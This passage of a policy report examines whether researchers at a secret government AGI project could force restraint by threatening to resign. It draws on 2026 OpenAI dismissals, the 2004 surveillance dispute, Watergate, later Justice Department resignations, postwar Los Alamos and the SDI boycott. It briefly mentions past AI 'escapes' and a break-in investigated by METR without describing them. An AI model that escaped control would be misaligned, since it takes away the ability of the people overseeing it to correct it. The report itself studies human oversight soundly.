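### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, had resigned the week before and criticised the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

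OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

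Whatever the motive, the dismissals could weaken later protests because they removed people with low thresholds, who spoke early and drew others in. Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the July letter made popular. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They ended with the sentence the whole staff had posted in 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." This time there was no mass threat to resign. According to Wang, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter. They did not reinstate the three researchers.

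### Divided over further training

By November the disagreement had extended to whether to train the next model at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

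Neither company announced a general halt. Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. But OpenAI had released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, a week before the report, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 22 November Pachocki called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, so the staff who wanted restraint had the support of at least one senior colleague.

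These researchers are scarce, well paid and worried, and they have gained delays, outside scrutiny and changes of political position. Some executives already wanted most of these things or were under public pressure to accept them. There is no public case from 2026 in which researchers made a leading company abandon a training run that its executives were determined to finish. In 2023, OpenAI's staff did force a decision on people who had firmly refused it, but the staff were nearly united and had management on their side.

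### What a classified laboratory would take away

The first advantage that staff at a classified government laboratory would lack is another employer ready to hire them. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff because it had money, computing power and a commercial interest in their work. "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft," Nadella said that Monday, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. No company could openly offer to continue a classified project, and if the government were using most of the country's computing capacity, none would have the means to do so.

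Staff on a secret state project would also have no public count of signatures. They could not post their support online, and many might not know who else worked on the project. Secrecy would make it much harder for an organiser to get from the first ten names to the first hundred.

A state project would probably also lack a pending share sale, at least for scientists on a government salary. That could make them more independent, since their wealth wouldn't depend on one leader's return. But they would also lack a financial motive that 770 OpenAI employees shared despite their different views of AI safety.

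A state AGI laboratory would still depend on people it could not quickly replace, and a small group of them could still agree informally to refuse. But they would face a stronger opponent than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. One of OpenAI's four directors changed sides within three days, and investors opposed the board. A president would have a budget, a chain of command and the power to withdraw a security clearance.

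## Have resignations inside government ever stopped an executive decision?

At least twice, an American president has backed down when senior officials were about to resign together. In March 2004 George W. Bush gave up part of a secret surveillance program, and in January 2021 Donald Trump dropped a plan to replace his acting attorney general. In two other disputes, in October 1973 and February 2025, officials did resign and the government went ahead without them.

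All four disputes involved the Justice Department, and the people who threatened to resign were lawyers, not scientists. The 2004 case most resembles a state AGI project because the program was secret and the president had overridden the officials who were supposed to check it.

### The override of March 2004

In October 2001 President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect the content of some international calls and emails without a court order. Under the same program, code-named Stellar Wind, the agency also collected metadata in bulk, including records of who had called or emailed whom. Bush had to renew the program every month or two, and each time Attorney General John Ashcroft certified that the order was lawful. His signature was a customary check that no statute required.

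The fullest account of what followed is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). For about two years, the White House let only one lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, analyse whether the program was legal. After he left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith took over and found serious deficiencies in his analysis. Their main concern was the email records. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet ‘metadata’ logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*, the government's theory was that the NSA legally "acquired" a record only when an analyst selected it, not when the agency collected it.

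Goldsmith began raising these doubts with the White House in December 2003. By early March Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was exercising his powers. On 9 March, two days before the program was due to expire, Comey refused to certify it in its existing form. Vice President Dick Cheney told him that he was risking thousands of lives. Cheney had already suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the department's approval, and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, had replied, "I could have a problem with that."

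The next evening Bush sent Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to Ashcroft's bed in intensive care, but Comey got there first. Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow, explained what was wrong with the program, and said that Comey was the attorney general now.

On 11 March, less than two days after the refusal, Bush renewed the program, and Gonzales certified it in Ashcroft's place. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, agreed to carry on. He gave three reasons: congressional leaders had supported continuing (three of them later disputed this), the Justice Department had approved the program for two and a half years, and the NSA's own lawyers thought it was legal.

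### The resignations that nobody had to submit

Comey drafted a resignation letter after the hospital visit, and Goldsmith wrote one at about the same time. Comey later named eight people, including Mueller, who he believed were ready to resign. Ashcroft's chief of staff thought Ashcroft would probably resign too, and asked the others to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to join them.

Daniel Levin, another of the eight, gave Comey a signed resignation and let him decide how to use it. Levin wasn't certain that Goldsmith was right about the law, but he thought the hospital visit was outrageous. His letter went further than Robert Bacher's at Los Alamos because Levin let somebody else decide when he would leave.

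James Baker, who ran the office that applied for surveillance warrants, considered resigning but stayed. He worried about what it would mean for the rule of law if the White House was willing to tolerate mass resignations. He also wanted to protect his staff and the government's relationship with the surveillance court, and as a career official he could not easily be removed for a while.

In a letter handwritten at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller withdrew the FBI from the program unless the attorney general clarified that it was legal, and said he would have to resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue. The withdrawal threatened the program's operation as well as its reputation, because FBI agents worked at the NSA and followed up its leads. Of the actions in this case, it most closely resembles a scientist refusing to work on a project without resigning.

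Card had heard reports of a large number of resignations on the night of 10 March, but Bush signed the order the next morning. Bush began to relent on 12 March, after Comey and Mueller had each spoken to him alone. He complained to Comey that he was hearing about the problems at the last minute, and Comey replied that the president's staff had known for weeks. Comey also told him that Mueller was about to resign. Bush then called Mueller in, said he did not want him to go, and told him to work out with Comey and the agencies how to meet the legal objections.

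The dispute lasted another five days. On 16 March Comey wrote that he could find no legal basis for part of the program. Gonzales telephoned Mueller to ask whether he would resign if Bush went ahead regardless, and Mueller said he would seriously consider it. That evening Gonzales sent Comey a letter insisting that the president had already decided the legal question for the whole executive branch. But on 17 March word came that Bush had decided to change the program. The NSA Inspector General's report records that Bush withdrew the authority to collect bulk email and other internet records on 19 March, and that the NSA stopped collecting them on 26 March. The NSA continued to collect telephone records and to intercept calls and emails.

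Comey had let the FBI and his own department keep cooperating during the negotiations, so the collection he considered unlawful ran for 15 days after the override. That delay might be acceptable for a surveillance program, but a dangerous training run could do irreversible harm in that time.

### Was it the threat that changed Bush's mind?

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the prospect of mass resignations "appears to have been a significant factor" in the decision. It could not be certain because it could not interview key White House officials, including Card. It gave weight to Gonzales's call to Mueller because Gonzales was about to advise Bush on what to do. Gonzales denied that the resignations were the reason for the decision, but said executive privilege prevented him from explaining further.

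Bush's account supports the inspector general. In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, he recalled thinking about the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 and deciding not to repeat it. He feared that a walkout would wreck his administration and expose secret programs in the press. The presidential election was also eight months away.

Goldsmith recalled that people inside the Justice Department also feared resignations would "spark a panic" and reveal the program. The risk of exposure therefore strengthened the threat to resign, but it also made some officials reluctant to carry it out. Scientists who believe their project's secrets would help a rival could feel the same reluctance.

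### What the officials won

The NSA went without the bulk email records for 110 days. On 14 July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, allowed the collection to resume. Justice Department lawyers had based a new argument on a law about devices that record the addressing information of calls and messages. The NSA Inspector General wrote that the order "essentially gave NSA the same authority" as before, although it limited which data links the agency could tap and how many people could see the results.

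The judge added real constraints. Analysts could search the records only from an address they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist target, and could not rely solely on speech that the First Amendment protects. The NSA had to log each search, delete records after four and a half years, and ask the court for renewal every 90 days. The agency almost immediately broke limits it had proposed itself, and the court found that NSA staff had acted deliberately. Even so, the collection continued until 2011, apart from a brief period in 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

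Whether the officials succeeded depends on what they wanted. The FBI's general counsel, who was also prepared to resign, said the bureau's main concern was the rule of law, not privacy. By that standard they achieved a lot, because a judge now supervised surveillance the president had been conducting on his own authority. Anyone who objected to the surveillance itself got a pause of less than four months.

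Scientists who object that an AI system is dangerous would be in the second position. If their threat to resign led to a four-month halt, better paperwork and a judge's permission to resume the same training run, the system would be just as dangerous unless someone had used those months to reduce the danger.

### October 1973: the president finds a third man

The event Bush remembered began when Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, demanded recordings President Richard Nixon had made in the White House. On Saturday 20 October 1973, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, so he resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left.

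Robert Bork, the solicitor general, then became acting attorney general. He had made no such promise, and he dismissed Cox that evening. He thought of resigning afterwards, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had refused to dismiss Cox, urged him to stay because their own departures would otherwise have left the department without a clear leader.

The resignations made it obvious that something was wrong, though they did not prevent Cox's dismissal. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, and members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. Within three days he agreed to hand over the recordings Cox had wanted. On 1 November the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, with stronger protection against dismissal. Most of Cox's staff had stayed in their jobs, so Jaworski took over a working investigation. He sought more recordings in a case that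 reached the Supreme Court, which ruled against Nixon in July 1974. Nixon resigned in August.

The public reaction took effect quickly because the recordings still existed and another prosecutor could demand them. A public outcry after a dangerous AI system had escaped might come too late.

### January 2021: a threat made in the room

After losing the 2020 election, Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his claims of fraud. Jeffrey Clark, a department official, had drafted a letter telling Georgia's leaders that the department had significant concerns about the result. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign it because their investigations had found no fraud that could have changed the outcome. Trump considered replacing Rosen with Clark, who would sign the letter.

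On 3 January, before an Oval Office meeting with Trump, Donoghue asked the heads of the department's divisions what they would do if Clark took over, and they said they would resign. But Donoghue had told the head of the national security division to stay whatever happened, because he thought the division's work was too important to interrupt. An AGI project's leaders would probably make the same appeal to their most important staff, who would find it hard to resist.

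At the meeting, Donoghue warned Trump that he would lose the department's leaders at once, and perhaps hundreds more lawyers within days. Steven Engel, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, said that Clark would be left leading a graveyard. The White House counsel also opposed the plan. The counsel's deputy, Patrick Philbin, who had been prepared to resign in 2004, was in the room too. After nearly three hours, Trump decided to keep Rosen, and the letter never went out.

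Trump didn't need Rosen's signature because he already had a replacement willing to sign. But the letter was useful only if Georgia's legislators believed it, and they would have had little reason to if the department's leaders had all just resigned over it. Congress was due to count the electoral votes in three days, which left no time to rebuild the leadership. Trump gave up this plan but kept trying to overturn the election by other means.

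### February 2025: the department finds someone to sign

Trump's second administration was better prepared. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop their corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, their acting head, refused. She wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in return for dropping the case, which the lawyers denied. She resigned on 13 February.

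Bove moved the case to the department's Public Integrity Section in Washington, where the two most senior officials responsible for it resigned the same day, and three colleagues followed. Hagan Scotten, a lead prosecutor in New York, resigned the next day and wrote that the department would eventually find somebody foolish or cowardly enough to file the motion. Bove gave the section's remaining lawyers about an hour to find someone to sign it. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed, reportedly to save his colleagues from being fired. He, another official and Bove signed the motion.

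At least seven people had left in two days, and their reasons were public almost immediately. The department still got the case dismissed, but not on the terms it wanted. Bove had asked for a dismissal that would let the government bring the charges back later. The resignations drew attention to the risk that the administration would hold the charges over the mayor. To remove that risk, Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case permanently in April.

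The scandal did Bove little harm. The president's party controlled both houses of Congress, and in July the Senate confirmed him as an appeals court judge.

### Why two threats worked

| Dispute | Who was ready to leave | Who could act instead | Who would have known | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Attorney general and his deputy | The solicitor general | Everyone, that night | Cox lost his job, but a new prosecutor continued the case |
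| March 2004 | Acting attorney general, FBI director and several others | The White House counsel could sign, but nobody could quickly replace the whole group | Few people at first, but so many departures would have needed explaining | One kind of collection stopped for 110 days, then resumed under a court order |
| January 2021 | Nearly all the department's leaders | Clark could sign, but not run the department alone | Everyone, within hours | Rosen stayed and the letter was never sent |
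| February 2025 | At least seven prosecutors | Others in the section, and Bove himself | Everyone, within days | The case ended, but the government could not revive it |

In every dispute, the president or his appointees could find someone to sign. The threats succeeded when much of the leadership was ready to leave together and the president learned this before anyone had left. In 1973 and 2025, officials left one after another, so their superiors could keep asking the next official until one agreed. If a project's staff refused one by one, their managers could do the same.

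Publicity helped only when the president had reason to fear it. Nixon faced a hostile Congress, and Bush faced an election. In 2025, neither Congress nor voters were likely to punish the administration soon.

### What a scientist has that a lawyer lacks

Gonzales could sign as easily as Comey could, but a scientist may have spent years learning how to keep a large training run stable, and her replacement can't learn that overnight. Scientists can therefore cause delay, whereas the officials' power came almost entirely from exposure.

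In the earlier example, ten scientists demand a six-week halt, and their walkout would cause 20 weeks of delay plus exposure as bad as another 10. The president should therefore yield if the chance of a walkout is above 20 percent (6 ÷ 30). If secrecy prevented the exposure, that threshold would rise to 30 percent (6 ÷ 20). If the project could replace all ten scientists at once but the exposure remained, it would rise to 60 percent (6 ÷ 10). The scientists' leverage in this example depends more on their scarce skills than on the threat of a scandal.

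A senior official's resignation can cause a much larger scandal than a scientist's. If the director of the FBI had resigned, journalists would have asked why, even if he could not tell them. Few people outside a secret laboratory would notice if a specialist in training large models left, and the law would limit what she could tell them.

Comey and Mueller could also speak to the president alone, while a scientist's warning might pass through several managers with reasons to soften it. A senior official prepared to resign alongside the scientists could take their warning directly to the president and attract attention they could not. The safety board's chair would be an obvious candidate.

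### The threats we don't hear about

The public learned about the 2004 dispute slowly. *The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005, and Comey described the hospital visit to the Senate in 2007. Congress then ordered the inspectors general to investigate. Their full report stayed secret until a partly declassified version was released in April 2015, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version*. A smaller dispute in the same program might never have become public.

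William Binney's departure from the NSA became known even though it failed to stop the surveillance he objected to. Binney, a mathematician who had been among the agency's senior technical staff, retired in October 2001 because he believed it had begun to spy on Americans unconstitutionally, using parts of software he had helped design. His skills were much closer to an AI scientist's than Comey's were, but the program no longer needed him because the software was already written. Most of the public heard his reasons about a decade later.

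Some successful threats must also have stayed secret, because a president who gives way has no reason to mention it. But a cabinet member's failed threat usually becomes public when he resigns, while a technical specialist can retire without anyone asking why. The known cases therefore probably make threats inside secret programs look more effective than they are, particularly for people of Binney's rank.

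## What does a project lose when key people leave?

A project with work still to do loses the output of anyone who leaves, unlike the NSA when Binney left. It may also lose knowledge that they never wrote down, which slows the colleagues who relied on it. If they left because they thought the work was dangerous, the project has also lost the people most likely to object to its next order, and its leaders may welcome that.

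### What economists have measured

It is hard to tell how much a department loses when scientists leave, because good scientists tend to leave places that are already in decline. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, avoided this problem by studying two shocks that had little to do with a department's quality. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments suffered much more than others, so he could compare their output afterwards.

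Losing 10 percent of its scientists to dismissal reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. If departments' outputs follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run. Dismissing star scientists caused much larger losses.

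In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. According to *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), a press release about an early version of the study, the fall came only several years after the death. A project that needs one or two more years might therefore finish before this loss had much effect.

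A star scientist's absence can also help others. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 life scientists who died early. Collaborators published much less in the dead scientist's subfields, but everyone else published 8.6 percent more there. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the subfield. Newcomers cannot freely join a secret project, but a team inside it might get to try an approach that the departed star had opposed.

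None of these settings is much like a well-funded crash program. A university department may take years to fill a chair, whereas a government can offer several times the usual salary or immediately move people from less urgent work. German departments also had to recruit under a regime that had just excluded many of the best candidates. These differences suggest that a crash program would lose less than the studies imply. But academics mostly work on separate papers, and one person's absence rarely stops the rest of a department. If a project's tasks depend on one another as closely as in Kremer's O-ring model, losing one key person could reduce its output by far more than 8 percent.

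### Los Alamos after the war

Los Alamos is a closer match, because most of its staff left within months of finishing the bomb. They did not coordinate their departure or demand anything. According to *Los Alamos*, a short history of the laboratory, the staff fell from 3,000 at its wartime peak to nearly 1,000 by October 1945. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists eight scientists who had led the laboratory's technical divisions during the war, including Robert Bacher, Robert Wilson and Enrico Fermi. All eight had left by February 1946.

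Most left for ordinary reasons. Universities wanted their professors back and offered good salaries, students wanted to finish their degrees, and about 1,600 drafted technicians wanted to leave the army. That winter the water pipes froze for weeks, and the army had to truck water up from the Rio Grande. Norris Bradbury, the physicist who succeeded Oppenheimer as director, had himself planned for a staff about a third of the wartime size, partly because he had too few houses for families.

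Technical work almost stopped in the first months. Y-12's *Production work up for grabs* recounts that in September 1946 the physicist John Manley warned General Groves that the laboratory could not maintain the nuclear strength the United States had advertised to the world. Manley was mainly concerned about the rapid loss of scientists. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, that by early 1947 the laboratory was "but a shell of the wartime organization". The commission had just taken over from the army. That April the commissioners told President Truman that the supply of bombs was very small, and the number visibly shocked him. The country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

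The departures caused only part of this shortage, and Los Alamos would have been short of plutonium even with its wartime staff. The graphite in the plutonium reactors at Hanford had swollen and distorted the tubes that held the fuel, so the army had shut down the oldest of the three and was running the others at reduced power. The process for extracting plutonium also wasted nearly all the uranium that went through it.

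The people who remained could still repeat what their predecessors had done. In July 1946 they supplied two Nagasaki-type bombs for tests against ships at Bikini Atoll, and both exploded with almost the same efficiency as the earlier ones. The tests occupied about an eighth of the staff for nearly nine months, and the division that engineered the bombs almost stopped developing anything new. Another type of bomb urgently needed testing, but the laboratory chose the proven design, partly because it expected severe criticism if a new one performed badly.

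Bradbury told the Commission in a letter that November that the wartime staff had developed many parts of the bomb almost entirely by trial and error, so his scientists were now trying to understand why those parts worked. He also wrote that the laboratory no longer had enough people whose main job was to assemble bombs, although it could probably still assemble them "in a grave national emergency".

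For help with such problems, Los Alamos hired many of its former scientists as consultants. In August 1946, 57 outsiders, including consultants and staff from the project's other laboratories, attended a conference there. This remedy depends on people leaving on good terms. Some who left had strong convictions about further weapons work, and scientists who resign from an AGI project in protest would probably not return to explain their notes.

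The rest of the recovery took money and political attention. The laboratory relaxed wartime pay limits and offered drafted technicians civilian jobs, with help getting an early discharge if they stayed at least six months. Groves improved the housing and moved routine production elsewhere, partly to the chemical company Monsanto, according to OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War*. Bradbury filled most of the vacant leadership posts with people who had already worked at the laboratory for some time. The Commission then made rebuilding the laboratory its first priority. New designs passed their tests in the spring of 1948, more than two and a half years after the war.

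A president racing to build AGI would expect a faster recovery than Los Alamos had. For the first year after the war, nobody knew who would control atomic energy or whether the laboratory would stay open, and Congress did not pass a law on atomic energy until August 1946. An AGI project could raise salaries the day after a walkout. But the episode suggests that a depleted staff can keep using a working design even though it needs a long time to produce a better one. A walkout might therefore delay the next model while doing little to stop the project from using its current one.

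### A boycott that left the work to others

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence, widely known as "Star Wars". By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985).

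By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed, 3,700 of them faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. Physics Today reported majorities in 59 physics departments that the organisers classed as research departments. No protest discussed earlier in this report won over as large a share of a profession's leading members.

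The Pentagon hardly needed the scientists who joined the boycott. Its office for university research on SDI said it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 percent of them. If two-thirds of those applicants had joined the boycott, 1,000 proposals would still have competed for about 300 grants. The Pentagon had an interest in sounding unworried, and the number of proposals doesn't measure their quality. But Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who described the signatories to the newspaper, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

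The program's chief scientist, James Ionson, said that most of the signatories worked in fields that were of no use to it. If he was right, those signatories were refusing work that the Pentagon had not planned to offer them. Oppenheimer's recruits in 1943 were far fewer but had much more leverage, because he needed those particular people.

Around that time, Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that had helped inspire SDI, resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The Scientist's *So They Say* describes how he sold his house, called in sick with the flu and went into hiding. Losing him probably mattered more to Livermore than several hundred signatures from people who had never worked there, though SDI continued without him.

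The organisers were also trying to influence Congress. Their pledge, as reproduced by the American Physical Society, argued that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a dubious program when it was seeking such names to win more money. A boycott can influence Congress even if every vacancy attracts many applicants. The signatories had more reason to hope that they would affect the budget than that they would cause a staff shortage.

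### What would stay behind at an AGI project

A scientist who resigns from an AGI project leaves behind the code, the computing clusters and the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Her former colleagues can keep running the finished model without her. Unlike Bradbury's staff, who could not copy a bomb, they can also copy the model onto more machines.

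Her skill in large training runs is harder to keep. A run may use many thousands of chips for months, and some of the chips will fail. The model's error may also rise suddenly for no obvious reason. She then has to decide whether to wait, change a setting, or go back to an earlier saved copy and skip the data that seems to have caused the trouble. The logs record what she did, but they are less likely to include the explanations she rejected or why she was suspicious of a graph that looked normal to everyone else.

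We can only guess how much time this knowledge saves, but we can work out what follows from different guesses. Suppose the rest of the run in the opening case will bring eight serious faults, and the specialist would need half a day to diagnose each one, while her replacement would need three days. If she leaves, the run finishes about three weeks (20 days) late, rather than the 20 weeks assumed in the earlier examples. If the president still counts exposure as 10 weeks and a halt as 6, he should yield only if the chance of a walkout is above 46 percent (6 ÷ (10 + 3)).

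If the replacement misjudges one fault so badly that the project has to throw away the first two months of training, the delay grows by about nine weeks and the threshold falls to about 27 percent (6 ÷ 22). The specialist's leverage therefore comes largely from the possibility of such a mistake, which the president's advisers may find easy to dismiss because it has not happened yet.

The project can protect itself against losing a key scientist by having a second person sit beside her during one full run. It can also require her to write down her reasoning, though she may guess that this is meant to make her easier to replace. AI systems may eventually diagnose the faults themselves. She probably has the most leverage during a difficult run that nobody else has managed before, and much less if she resigns between runs.

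### Would merging the laboratories help?

A government that merged rival AI companies would start with more people who can do each job. Suppose four companies each have ten specialists in large training runs. If all ten left one company, it would have no specialists left, but a merged project that lost the same ten would still have 30. To pose the same threat to the merged project, an organiser would have to persuade all 40, many of whom were recently competitors and do not yet trust one another.

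The spare specialists may be less useful than they look, at least at first. Each company has its own software and unwritten habits, so an engineer who has run three large models at one company may need months to learn another's system. The project might also use its 40 specialists to run four times as many experiments, leaving no spare people if ten left. And if all 40 refused, there would be no American rival to hire replacements from.

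Merging laboratories can also cause scientists to leave. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission considered moving much of its research to a central laboratory, because nuclear scientists were scarce and its laboratories were competing for them. Hewlett and Duncan recount that Fermi could not see how the group designing a reactor at Oak Ridge could simply be ordered to move to Chicago. The Commission's scientific advisers liked the idea, but would not urge even a partial merger if the scientists strongly opposed it.

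A merger seems likely to weaken a small group's threat to leave once the project has spent a year or so teaching everyone the same system. Before then, it might give the scientists a good opportunity to make such a threat, because they would all share a recent grievance and colleagues from the other companies could not easily replace them.

### Who leaves first

After the war, the staff of Los Alamos disagreed about what the laboratory was for. One group, headed by one of its most senior members, wanted to abandon it and leave it as a monument. Another wanted only peaceful research, and a third thought bomb work had to continue. In May 1946 Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would stop paying for departing staff to travel home. This led undecided staff to make up their minds, as he had intended. Truslow and Smith considered those who stayed to be committed to the laboratory's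 success.

Bradbury wanted a stable staff, and many people had left for reasons unrelated to their views on weapons. Even so, those who thought the laboratory should close had little reason to stay. The remaining staff and later recruits built the hydrogen bomb.

When worried staff leave, those who remain are less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect is behind Hirschman's worry about exit. OpenAI may have gone through something similar in 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said, and he thought people were individually giving up.

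The best-known departures came in May, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, though some members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. The company said it was proud of its safety record and set up a committee to advise on safety decisions.

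Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone who had left. But they show how quickly such departures could change a project. Suppose 30 people on a staff of 100 would refuse to continue a run that the safety board had forbidden. If 14 of those 30 leave over an earlier dispute, and only two of their 14 replacements would refuse, the number of potential refusers falls from 30 to 18, though the staff is as large as before and its output may be as high.

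The effect on a collective refusal could be larger than one would expect from these numbers. The most worried people probably have the lowest thresholds for refusing, so their departure may remove the first few refusers whom the other 18 were waiting for. Losing them would also weaken the formal veto, because the safety board would rely on the technical staff for evidence, and fewer sceptics would have examined that evidence before it reached the board.

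However, the selection effect need not be permanent. Two years after these departures, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. By then new people had joined, and that summer's escapes had given everyone a new reason to worry. A project that recruits mainly for loyalty might find it harder to replace the sceptics it loses.

### Should a worried scientist stay?

The selection effect is the strongest reason for a worried scientist to stay. If she resigns, her successor may be less careful and less willing to refuse a dangerous order. If she stays, she can continue her safety research and see the test results herself. She can also still resign later, when the project may need her more. Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI, where he thought he had probably made a positive difference.

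The main objection to her staying is that it makes the project look safer than it is. The SDI pledge made the same argument about universities lending their names to the program. A president who has overridden his safety board could tell Congress that the country's most respected safety researcher still works on the project, and secrecy might prevent her from explaining that she disagrees with him. The argument that a successor would be worse can also be made every month, whatever the project has done, so someone who accepts it without conditions will never leave.

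Her own judgement may also change. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. He was not surprised that companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race. He had been thinking of resigning since before the November 2023 board crisis, and wished he had done so sooner.

What a project loses when someone resigns depends largely on their job. If an engineer who keeps the training run going resigns, the project loses her labour as well as her good name. A safety researcher's resignation may not delay the run at all, and could speed it up if she was the person asking for more tests. She therefore has a better case for staying, as long as her findings still reach someone who can act on them. If the president has stopped listening to the board and her managers have stopped passing on her results, her staying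 mostly helps the project look responsible.

Either of them could decide in advance what would make her leave. While she still trusts her own judgement, she could write down that she will resign if the project continues a run after the board has voted to stop it, and give a copy to a colleague. Bacher's conditional resignation of 1943 worked in much the same way, and he could stay for nearly three years without reconsidering every month whether he should.

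## How do clearances and secrecy weaken the threat?

A scientist in a classified project might not be able to put a conditional resignation in writing, as Bacher did. A letter saying she would resign if the president overrode the safety board could reveal secret facts, and she could not keep a copy at home or give one to a friend outside the project. Similar restrictions would affect her from the day she applied. Suppose a secret government project wants to recruit her for her skill at keeping large training runs stable, which she now does at an AI company, and that she grew up in China and became an American citizen ten years ago.

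### Getting in

Executive Order 12968, which sets the basic rules for clearances, reserves them for U.S. citizens, though agencies may give limited access to a foreigner with rare expertise. This excludes much of the field. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, about 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are several years old, and some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, but a project limited to citizens would still start without many of the best researchers.

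She then has to wait for her clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that contractors' staff wait 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives only 60 days for the investigation, but it leaves out the slowest 10 percent of cases and covers more than contractors. Older official figures are even less reliable. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that 86 percent of the timeliness data it checked for 2024 was inaccurate and that much of what agencies had reported since 2020 understated the wait.

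Investigators will ask about the scientist's debts, foreign contacts and family. Her parents still live in Shanghai, and an agency may refuse a clearance to someone with close relatives in a hostile country, even if she has behaved well. If she gets the clearance, her parents' address will stay in her file.

The clearance process probably selects for people willing to obey, even though no one asks applicants whether they would disobey an order to continue a forbidden run. A researcher with serious doubts about a secret AGI project has little reason to spend eight months trying to join it.

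### Work in compartments

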